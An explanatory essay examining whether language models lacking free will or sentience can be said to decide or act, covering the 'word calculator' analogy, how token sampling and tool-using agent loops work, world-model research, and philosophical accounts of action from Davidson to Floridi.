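# Whether language models without free will or sentience can be said to decide or act

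## The "word calculator" claim and how a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Running it repeatedly produces whole replies, and most chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on such models. Companies now also connect them to web browsers, code editors and customer databases, so their output has effects outside the chat. People describe what these systems do with ordinary verbs of action, saying that a chatbot "decided" to refuse or an assistant "deleted" a file. Some object that these verbs are a mistake because a language model is only a "word calculator".

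The full objection is that a language model only calculates which words are likely to come next, so it doesn't decide or do anything. On this view, safety constraints on the model (trained refusals, restricted permissions, testing before release, legal duties on its maker) are therefore unjustified until it has free will.

Each step of the argument needs its own support. The claim that the model only calculates is about a mechanism, and engineers can check it. The conclusion that it decides nothing also requires the philosophical premise that whatever only calculates cannot decide. The conclusion about constraints requires the premise that free will is what makes it reasonable to put limits on a thing, which is a claim about justification. Even if we grant that present models have neither free will nor sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, the argument is still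 incomplete because neither premise follows from that.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase goes back at least to 2 April 2023, when the software developer Simon Willison used it to give practical advice in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*. People were using ChatGPT as a search engine and getting invented facts, so Willison suggested pasting the facts into the prompt and having the model work on them, for example by summarising an essay, answering a question from given paragraphs, suggesting a title or rewriting a text in the voice of a seventeenth-century pirate. He was writing about what the tools are good for and took no position on whether they decide anything.

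Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the phrase to a larger audience. Altman told students at Keio University in Tokyo in June 2023 that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", according to The Star's *Homework will 'never be the same' says ChatGPT founder* (2023), and used the phrase again at Harvard the following May. Both times Altman was discussing homework, and the point was that schools had feared calculators and then adapted to them. In the Harvard interview, published as the Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), Altman also said of such tools that "there are going to have to be real limits".

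The programmer Stephen Diehl makes a much stronger claim in an undated essay, *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*. Diehl holds that language models match patterns in a huge body of text and have no model of the world. On this view, they also have no beliefs, and so no knowledge, if knowledge is justified true belief. Diehl adds that they cannot tell truth from falsehood because "they have no internal conception of either", but allows that some future architecture might do better.

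In September 2025, Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, defended the label in *Actually, AI is a 'word calculator'*, published in The Conversation and republished by ScienceAlert. He argues that English speakers say "salt and pepper" and "strong tea", and find "pepper and salt" and "powerful tea" odd, because they have absorbed how often words occur together. Language models do the same on a vast scale, and for Milak they are "always just calculating", whatever companies mean by "thinking" or "reasoning". But if speakers also compute which words feel right, calculation alone cannot be what separates models from people. This is a problem for anyone who argues that models don't decide because they calculate. Milak says the difference is that models lack direct access to the knowledge, behaviour and emotions that language is about.

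None of these four writers concludes that safety constraints must wait until models have free will, and anyone who does needs an argument beyond the calculator analogy. Willison has called agents built on language models "inherently dangerous" because "they can make poor decisions". In *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (2025), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro noted how well the analogy suits the companies that sell the systems: "A neutral tool needs no accountability, no audits, no shared governance."

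### How the next token comes out

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. In Willison's example in *How coding agents work* (2026), "the cat sat on the " becomes a list of six integers. The network turns that list into a long vector that summarises the context so far, then compares this vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The result is one raw score for each of the vocabulary's tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

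Training sets the numbers that produce those scores. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Seth Lazar, 2024) describes the usual stages. Developers first adjust the network until it is good at predicting missing tokens in a large body of text. They then train it on examples of helpful answers. Finally, human raters compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm uses a predictor of their ratings to adjust the model again. A high score in a finished chatbot therefore reflects what raters preferred as well as what is frequent on the internet. Descriptions of the model as a pattern matcher tend to leave out the raters' influence.

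A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, states the version with a temperature setting. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the lead of "mat" grows.

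| Temperature | "mat" (score 2) | "sofa" (score 1) | "roof" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the software samples the next token, picking it at random according to the probabilities. Temperature changes only how often the less probable tokens come up. It "does not change what the model knows", according to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

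Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged, but it can still spoil a text by occasionally picking one of the thousands of very improbable tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the common remedies. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With k = 2 or a share of 0.9, "roof" drops out of the example, and the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

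The model adds each token it produces to the context, then runs the whole computation again to produce the next one. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto summarize this as a loop of predicting a word, appending it and predicting again. Each step is simple, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with every token. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens.

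"It only calculates" is right as an account of the mechanism. Even the random draw is calculated, since it comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output is fully determined by its starting state. (Whether a random draw could ever amount to a choice is a separate question.) But a correct description of a system's arithmetic does not establish the word "only", because other descriptions of the system may also be correct.

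### The loop with tools

A model on its own only produces text, which affects the world when other software acts on it. In Willison's example, the instructions tell the model that it can look up the weather by writing the name of a function and a city between two markers. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes the function call. The surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, finds the call, runs the function and adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the context. The model then generates an answer from it. If the function runs commands on a computer, the same procedure can delete files. The tool can also be an ordinary calculator, and Lazar mentions models that use one because their own arithmetic is unreliable.

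A language-model agent repeats this process without a person at each turn. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He also quotes with approval a ruder definition from the entrepreneur Solomon Hykes, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". Hydari and Iqbal break each round of the loop into parts. The agent's state includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside systems. The model generates text from that state. The harness parses the text into an action, and the outside system returns an observation, which is added to the state for the next round.

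Their running example is a customer-support agent with tools for looking up accounts, issuing credits and passing a case to a human. Suppose that the three tokens in the table above each begin a different call, the first to issue a credit, the second to look up the account and the third to pass the case on. At temperature 1, about two in three customers who send the same message get the credit immediately, and about one in eleven goes to a human. At temperature 0, they all get the credit. The choice of token, which would affect only the wording in a chat, here affects who gets money.

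The claim that "it just outputs text" is correct if "it" means the model, but the support agent is a larger system that issues credits. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to replay the whole record each time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), accordingly defines the agent as the model plus the harness.

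### Where the comparison with a calculator fails

Willison's original post included an objection from the writer and programmer Andy Baio that a calculator gives the same answer every time and a language model does not. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts deterministic calculators with models that sample. Chatbots do vary in ordinary use, but this is a weak basis for distinguishing them from calculators. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output repeats exactly if one fixes the model, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical details of the hardware. Commercial services seldom allow that much control, partly because the way they batch requests can shift the probabilities slightly. The variation therefore comes from how companies run the models, and a calculator with a random-number key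 would have it too.

In *Word calculators don't add up*, a reply that Willison quoted in December 2023, Anthony Bucci observes that a calculator has a well-defined range of uses and a set of "well-understood and expected behaviors" that follow from pressing its keys. A chatbot has neither, since its uses are open-ended and nobody has specified them in advance. This matters more for safety than repeatability does. A manufacturer can test a calculator against what it is supposed to do, but the maker of a general chatbot has no complete list of expected behaviors to test against.

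Voinea and colleagues, who write about education, separate work with a tool into input, transformation and output. When friends use a calculator to split a restaurant bill, it does the division, but someone still has to recognize that division is the right operation, choose the numbers and interpret the result. A language model can take over all of that, including framing the problem, which is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by deciding what to do.

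Only some of the differences Rodriguez Louro lists concern what the systems do. Unlike calculators, language models invent legal cases, persuade people and reproduce the prejudices of their training data. The list also includes the Kenyan workers who sifted traumatic content for a dollar or two an hour, and the water that data centres consume. These are serious complaints about the industry, but they have no bearing on whether a model decides.

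The phrase still works as a warning, which is close to the limited purpose Willison gave it. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) weighs Willison's view against Bucci's and finds the phrase effective at discouraging people from using chatbots as search engines, but poor at giving them a positive idea of how to use one.

### Diehl's claims about world models

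Diehl's essay needs more evidence than the others do, because Diehl claims that present models lack even the architecture in which understanding could develop. The main objection is that they have a "complete absence of a world model". A world model is an internal representation of how things are in some domain, beyond statistics about words.

The best-known evidence against this comes from Othello-GPT, a small network with the same general design as chatbots, trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, although nobody had given it the rules. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026) treats this as the start of a line of work on representations that emerge in training. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) recounts that other teams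 have found representations of sentiment, space and time, and have altered such internal states to see whether the output changes. Intervening in this way is the more telling test, because only intervention shows that the network uses the information it contains.

The same literature also contains many reservations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts the findings on game states and geographical coordinates, but calls the models "often reactive rather than truly predictive" and points to failures to track a changing situation over several steps. *Few-Shot Demonstrations* cites an argument that some representations may exist inside a model without being available for its next prediction. According to its title, a few worked examples in the prompt bring them into use. *Three-in-One World Model* still calls the matter a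 central open question, and the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has one section on the evidence for and another on the evidence against.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a model of the world. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation* (2026) reports that Taniguchi and colleagues distinguish an individual's internal model of the world from the aggregate structure carried by a whole population's language. They think language models lack such an internal model but can acquire the aggregate structure from text.

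Diehl's remark about "no internal conception" of truth is harder to test. The nearest evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey planted the representation of a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The results make it hard to argue that nothing inside a model functions as a concept, but the experiments tested planted concepts and earlier intentions, so they neither support nor refute Diehl's narrower claim about truth.

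The claim that language models have no world model at all is no longer tenable, but there is good support for the weaker claim that their world models are patchy and break easily. Neither result establishes whether a language model is a calculator, because a world model inside a network also consists of arithmetic. Having a world model matters to the argument only if deciding requires one.

### Sentience, free will, agency and moral responsibility

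Disputes about whether language models are "word calculators" often confuse four properties. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Free will is the control that people think someone must have over their choices for those choices to be their own, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. Agency is the capacity to act. Someone is morally responsible for what they have done if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it.

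Ordinary cases show that feeling, acting and being to blame don't always go together. A mouse presumably feels pain, and it acts when it takes food from the larder, but nobody blames it. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has strong feelings and certainly acts, yet most people would excuse the clerk, and some would add that the choice was not free. The customer-support agent is an agent by the definition in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook if it performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback, and that definition doesn't mention feelings.

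Even if language models lack sentience and free will, it does not follow that they lack agency. Lacking free will may well mean that they are not morally responsible, since many philosophers define free will as whatever control responsibility requires. Willison also denies that they have agency in the sense that applies to people, who "form their own goals and intentions" and answer for the results. Agency in this sense requires more than running tools in a loop, and much of the disagreement about whether software "acts" is between people using these two different senses of agency.

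Willison supports the point about accountability with a 1979 IBM training slide: "A computer can never be held accountable." IBM's trainers concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The word-calculator argument relies on the same lack of responsibility, which the trainers took as a reason to restrict the machine.

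## What philosophers require for deciding and acting

Whether running tools in a loop counts as agency depends on what acting requires, which is disputed even for simple machines. In *Could AI become conscious?* (2026), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell asks whether a calculator does multiplication at all, or whether multiplication is "just an operation that's happening within it". Mitchell adds that the "reasoning" of Claude or ChatGPT might likewise be a lot of happenings in computer circuits.

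Philosophers of action study the general version of this question. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* quote Harry Frankfurt, who in 1978 described the problem as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". The leading answers require different things of an agent, so they classify software differently.

Three systems make useful test cases. The first is a pocket calculator, and the second is a chatbot that gives a single reply, recommending the lighter of two laptops to a user who travels a lot. The third is a language-model agent whose user wants to fly from Dublin to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros and land before six. The agent searches, compares fares and tries to pay, but the flight it picked has sold out, so it searches again and buys a ticket on another airline.

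### Reasons, guidance and plans

Most later philosophers either build on Donald Davidson's account or attack it. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), whose best-known papers on action date from 1963 and 1971, Davidson explains an action by a "primary reason", which consists of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The attitude and belief must also cause the action. People can have one reason for doing something but do it for another, and Davidson thinks that causation distinguishes the reason they acted on from the reason they merely had.

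A woman who flips a switch also lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. For Davidson these are descriptions of one action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch but not when described as alerting the prowler. An event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. A man who empties a cup on purpose, thinking that it holds tea, has therefore acted when he spills coffee, but he has not acted if the coffee spills because somebody jogs his arm. Errors also count as actions, since the person who makes one is trying to do something else: "a miscalculation is a calculation (though one that founders)".

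Davidson lists lying, cheating and taking a square root among the things that nobody can do unintentionally. A calculator has no intentions, so by this standard it has never taken a square root. The person who presses the square-root key takes the root, with the calculator's help. The flight-booking agent is harder to classify. The list of fares in its context functions like a belief about which flights are cheap, and the user's instruction, together with the dispositions that training gave the model, functions like a pro attitude. Both help to cause the purchase, since a different list or budget would have led to a different ticket. Much the same is true of the chatbot and its advice about laptops. But by Davidson's standard of rationality, a creature has beliefs and desires only as parts of a largely coherent pattern. Language models have a patchy picture of the world, so they meet that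 standard only partly at best.

A belief and a desire can also cause a movement without making it intentional. In Davidson's essay "Freedom to Act", a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he doesn't let go on purpose. Davidson had once hoped to give sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he concluded that he could not.

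Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) focuses on what happens during a movement rather than on what caused it. A movement is purposive if it adjusts to make up for interference, and it is an action if the creature itself guides it. A person's pupils widen usefully in the dark, but the person doesn't guide them. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls and still be guiding the car, because the driver is ready to intervene. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as the alternative to causal theories.

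Frankfurt meant this to cover simple animals. A spider acts when it walks across the ground, but not when a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out the reasoning. The same contrast between acting and mere happening exists in spiders' lives and in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in their case. Since the contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it in ours either.

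The argument is valid, but its premises are open to doubt. *Mind and Reality* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and cites research on spider cognition. One could also hold that the two contrasts are similar but not identical. *Questions about intentional action* (2009) suggests that part of the dispute is about what a theory should explain. Spiders act intentionally if an intentional action is a movement the creature guides, but not if it must be done self-consciously and deliberately. It seems sensible to distinguish several levels of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, and to count the spider's goal-directed activity as one of them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of action.

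A calculator does not compensate for anything, so if the user hits the wrong key, it carries on with the wrong number. A chatbot can correct itself halfway through an answer, but nothing outside the text interferes with it while it writes. The booking agent changes course when the flight sells out, which is the kind of adjustment Frankfurt had in mind. But a heating system with a thermostat also compensates, and Frankfurt requires the guidance to come from the agent, not from a mechanism inside it. It's less clear what "the agent itself" would be for a system made up of a model, a harness and tools than for a spider, where we have a fairly clear idea of the whole animal.

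Neither account so far covers deciding in much detail. Davidson counted deciding and computing as mental acts but set both aside as difficult examples. He had expected to explain intending easily in terms of acting with an intention, but intending came to seem the more basic notion. Michael Bratman made intending the centre of a theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose someone can stop at either of two bookshops on the way home, and her beliefs and desires favour neither. Once she settles on one, she stops weighing the question, works out a route, and turns down an invitation that would take her to the other side of town. For Bratman, intentions are parts of larger plans, which people fill in as they go. People tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it, need to work out how to carry it out, and rule out options that conflict with it. They need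 such plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

Computer scientists built programs based directly on Bratman's theory, with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. Van Duijn and colleagues still include such agents in their textbook. The booking agent stores its plans as text. If it writes "buy the flight first, then look for a hotel near the airport", the harness feeds that line back at every step, and later searches follow it. The written plan then guides later actions as Bratman says intentions do, provided that the agent keeps to it when a web page offers a distraction. Experiments would have to test whether it does. A chatbot that gives one reply settles what it recommends, but it does hardly anything afterwards that the recommendation could guide.

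### Agents with norms of their own

Biologists apply the language of action to living things much simpler than spiders. In a report on biological agency, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which an immune cell crawls between red blood cells after a zigzagging bacterium, catches it and engulfs it. "Chasing" seems the right word for this, even though the cell has no brain.

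In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object to the usual computer science definitions of an agent as anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, because these definitions take "acting" for granted. Their own definition has three conditions, all of which must hold.

The first requirement, individuality, is that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and Barandiaran and colleagues think a robot's unity also depends largely on an observer. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would also be an agent, whose boundary would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

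They call the second condition interactional asymmetry, meaning that the agent has to be the active side of the exchange. This is surprisingly hard to state. Spending energy is not the test, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence won't do either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of its environment and Q for the conditions under which they interact:

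dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side changes in a way that depends on both. The third breaks the symmetry because, during some interval T, the agent's own state alters p, which stands for some of the conditions of the exchange. The diver uses leg muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, whereas the person who slips does not cause such a change.

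The remaining condition, normativity, rules out the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which the patient's body produces but which aren't directed at any goal of the patient's. An agent must be able to fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. Planets don't meet this condition, because they cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. A cell does have such a standard. It falls apart unless it keeps its chemistry going, so some conditions are good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks. Having norms of this sort is not enough for acting, since a kitten being warmed by its mother has them, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food to sustain its metabolism meets all three conditions.

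The calculator and the chatbot plainly fail this test. I think most readers would agree that the booking agent fails it too, although it changes its environment. Engineers drew its boundary, the user supplied the budget and the arrival time, and it continues to exist whether or not anyone reaches Lisbon. The definition doesn't rule out all machines. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions never mention being alive. But an artificial agent would have to keep itself in existence through what it does.

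The verdict on software is less certain because Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that begin in society, as long as the individual internalizes them and success or failure makes a difference to it. In a language model, training comes closest to meeting these conditions, because raters' judgements changed the network and its later behaviour reflects them. Once the model is in use, however, a badly chosen flight usually leaves the network unchanged. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a continuous path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and nothing on that path resembles a system that people build, power and repair.

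### The intentional stance

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people predict alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and works out what it would rationally do.

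For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. His example was a chess computer. Its opponent cannot follow the circuits and probably doesn't know the program, but can expect it to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules. One can also say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it's colder, but this doesn't improve the prediction, since the thermostat's design predicts its behaviour just as well. Dennett thought that the thermostat, the chess computer and the person differ only in degree, and that there is no point between them where real belief begins.

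A calculator is at the same end of the scale as a thermostat. The booking agent is near the chess computer or beyond it. Anyone who knows what the user asked for can predict that the agent will search again when the flight sells out, which nobody could predict in practice from the scores assigned to tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

One worry about the intentional stance is that people will apply it to anything that talks. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) recalls Dennett's phrase "real pattern" and observes that some patterns vanish on closer inspection, like the staircases in Escher's drawings. Fleming is discussing consciousness, but one of his examples concerns intelligence and also applies to agency. A program may appear to play chess, then fail badly when someone adds a row to the board. A user of the intentional stance ought to vary the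 circumstances in the same way. If the booking agent buys a sensible ticket only when the airline's page has its usual layout, "it wants the cheapest flight" was a poor description of it.

The accounts give these verdicts on whether each system acts:

| Account | Pocket calculator | Chatbot, one reply | Flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire as causes | No | Only if its internal states count as beliefs and pro attitudes | The same, with better candidates for both |
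| Guidance by the creature | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the whole system does the guiding |
| Plans that settle conduct | No | Barely | Yes in function, if the plan holds |
| Self-maintaining individual | No | No | No |
| Intentional stance | Nothing gained | Yes, as far as its replies are predictable | Yes |

The calculator has the same result in every row, so these accounts preserve the intuition behind the phrase "word calculator". But only the requirement of self-maintenance puts the booking agent firmly in the same class as the calculator. The other accounts are about how information and goals now shape what a system does, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues also ask where the goals came from and what the system stands to lose. Some philosophers are much more permissive. In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman argue that some agents are inanimate and that some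 human actions are not intentional under any description.

The word "decide", like "agency", has two senses. In the functional sense, to decide is to settle on one of several options through an internal process that responds to information and goals. The booking agent does this with flights and the chatbot does it, more briefly, with laptops. A calculator doesn't, because nothing in it represents a goal that would make one answer to 7 × 8 better than another. In the accountable sense, to decide is to do this in a way that makes the decider an appropriate target of praise or blame. The table doesn't establish whether any software decides in this sense.

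### "It only calculates, so it does not decide"

The argument that whatever only calculates cannot decide would also rule out human decisions. A brain consists of cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, and no single cell decides anything. People nevertheless make decisions, so the fact that a system's parts only exchange signals does not show that the system cannot decide.

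A complete description of an event at one level does not rule out descriptions at other levels. In Davidson's example, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one event, and both descriptions are true. In the same way, buying the 7.40 flight could be the same event as a long series of multiplications and a payment request, with nothing added.

A scientist can reject the idea that the brain is a digital computer and still identify a decision by its function. Critics of language models may object that brains are not computers, and Mitchell agrees if "computation" means strings of the binary operations that transistors carry out. But according to Mitchell, researchers in computational neuroscience define operations such as tracking an animal's heading or "making a perceptual decision" in abstract terms, then work out how neural circuits perform them. One such operation is accumulating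 evidence until it reaches a threshold.

This shows that the inference fails, but its conclusion could still be true. A sand dune also consists of particles that obey physical laws, and it doesn't make decisions at any level of description. To show that a system decides, one needs higher-level evidence that it has options, that its choice changes with what it is told, and that the change serves a goal. The booking agent's ordinary work provides some of that evidence.

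John Searle denied that the comparison with brains was fair. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and receive perfect answers, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. His view relies on a distinction between derived and intrinsic intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A thirsty person's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality because it is about water whether or not anyone interprets it. On this view, the booking agent's "goal" of reaching Lisbon is like the thermometer reading, because people gave the symbols their meaning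 and only people have the goal.

Critics of Searle suggested connecting the program to cameras and motors. Searle replied that this would not give it understanding, because the man in the Chinese room could receive symbols from a camera and send symbols to a motor without knowing he was doing so. The same argument would apply to a language model with tools for buying flights.

A defender of the "word calculator" argument can't simply borrow this, though. Searle noted in the same paper that people who credit an adding machine with knowing how to add are speaking metaphorically, and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he argued that computation itself exists only relative to an observer. The machine has voltages, which people read as numbers. If Searle is right, the booking agent doesn't decide, but it also calculates only in the sense that people interpret it that way. "It only calculates"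 would then describe the machine itself no better than "it chose the cheaper flight".

Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he described a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. What its internal state means depends on the job people select it for. Dennett argued that human states get their meaning in a similar way, from natural selection, so our own intentionality is derived too. Searle's defenders can reply that evolution has no purposes to pass on, and that what thirst is about doesn't depend on a biologist's interpretation.

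The central question is whether a state's meaning involves anything beyond what the state does. Othello-GPT's representation of the board may steer the network's behaviour without an interpreter, and a state that does this fits the thermometer comparison badly. This would not persuade Searle, who never denied that symbols inside a machine have causes and effects. But causes and effects are enough for functional deciding, just as a chess computer can beat its opponent even if its goals are derived.

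In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio (2026) offers a newer sceptical argument that depends less on minds. Fenoglio holds that meaning and norms stay on the human side of any exchange with a language model. People decide whether an output counts as correct, and they answer for what follows from relying on it. Making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and Fenoglio writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Greater capability therefore would not enable a model to make commitments, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

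This is a serious argument about promises, assertions and accountability, but it is weaker against the functional sense of deciding. A child too young to make a binding promise still chooses between two toys. Fenoglio's criterion also does not depend on what a system can do, so it gives the same result for the calculator and the booking agent, and we cannot use it to determine whether only one of them selects among options.

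### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, agrees with the sceptics that language models understand nothing, but he thinks they can still act. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent or having to "reflect, consider or grasp anything".

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Maud van Lier disputes both parts of the description, arguing that ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful text alone. Someone has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it. On this view, the text is the work of a collaborative agent made up of a person and a model, and since the person thinks, the agent as a whole is not without intelligence. This fairly describes how people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits the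 booking agent less well. A traveller who instructs a human travel agent and sees nothing more until the ticket arrives has commissioned the booking, and most people wouldn't say the two made it together.

The other objection is about what "agent" means, and I find it the stronger of the two. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent, roughly, as a system that initiates a transformation in its environment or exerts power over it. They use a human being called Jan as an example, and accept that on this definition "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake". Van Lier replies that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force". The same reply applies to anyone who argues against the word-calculator view that language models obviously act because they have effects.

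As an alternative, van Lier adopts the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that agents are things that matters can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it settles when, by which route and how fast. Van Lier uses Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" to explain how such behaviour can be both predictable and free. The phrase means that an agent follows stable patterns that others can learn to expect, but can always depart from them. These patterns depend on the kind of thing the agent is, its history and its surroundings.

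van Lier doesn't reach a verdict on language models. Their training might count as a personal history, and the random element in sampling might supply the indeterminacy. The suggestion about sampling looks wrong to me. If it were right, an operator who raised the temperature setting from 0 to 1 would turn a non-agent into an agent, although the model's information and goals stayed exactly as they were. A better question of van Lier's is whether a model can choose not to respond. A chatbot always produces some text, even if the text is a refusal. The booking agent can end its loop without buying anything and report that no flight meets the conditions, which is at least closer to leaving something undone.

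### Whether acting requires sentience

None of the accounts in the table lists feeling as a condition. Requiring desire does not add that condition, because Davidson's pro attitudes include social conventions and economic prejudices as well as urges. The bacterium that swims towards its food also qualifies as an agent without evidence that it feels pleasure.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit call a system an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. Their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table. They argue that organized groups, such as companies and committees, can meet the same conditions. Someone might object that only the members of a group decide anything. List and Pettit respond with a voting puzzle in which a university committee appoints a candidate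 only if she both teaches well and does good research.

| | Teaches well? | Good research? | Appoint her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the committee cannot adopt the majority view on every question. If it votes on the two conditions and binds itself to the result, it appoints the candidate even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. In a sense, the decision belongs to the committee but not to Ben or Cara.

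In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), List argues tentatively that group agents, such as committees, lack conscious experience. If he is right and committees can make decisions, then sentience is not required for deciding.

A critic can answer that Ann, Ben and Cara are all sentient, whereas nothing inside a language model is. The example therefore shows that the decider itself need not feel, but not that one could build a decider entirely from parts that don't. Showing that requires cases like the cylinder robot, which rely on the functional definition that the critic may reject. Tomczyk also doubts that accounts based on intention work for groups, and argues that only the self-maintenance account can establish autonomous agency for groups and for combinations of people and machines.

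Some of the firmest opponents of machine consciousness also distinguish doing from feeling. In *Nature* in 2026, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming quotes them as describing intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". In a separate talk reported by MediaPost, Seth said that intelligence "is all about doing", while consciousness is about feeling and being. Even if they are right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that a machine that feels nothing also does nothing, because they accept that machines can be intelligent and they understand intelligence as doing.

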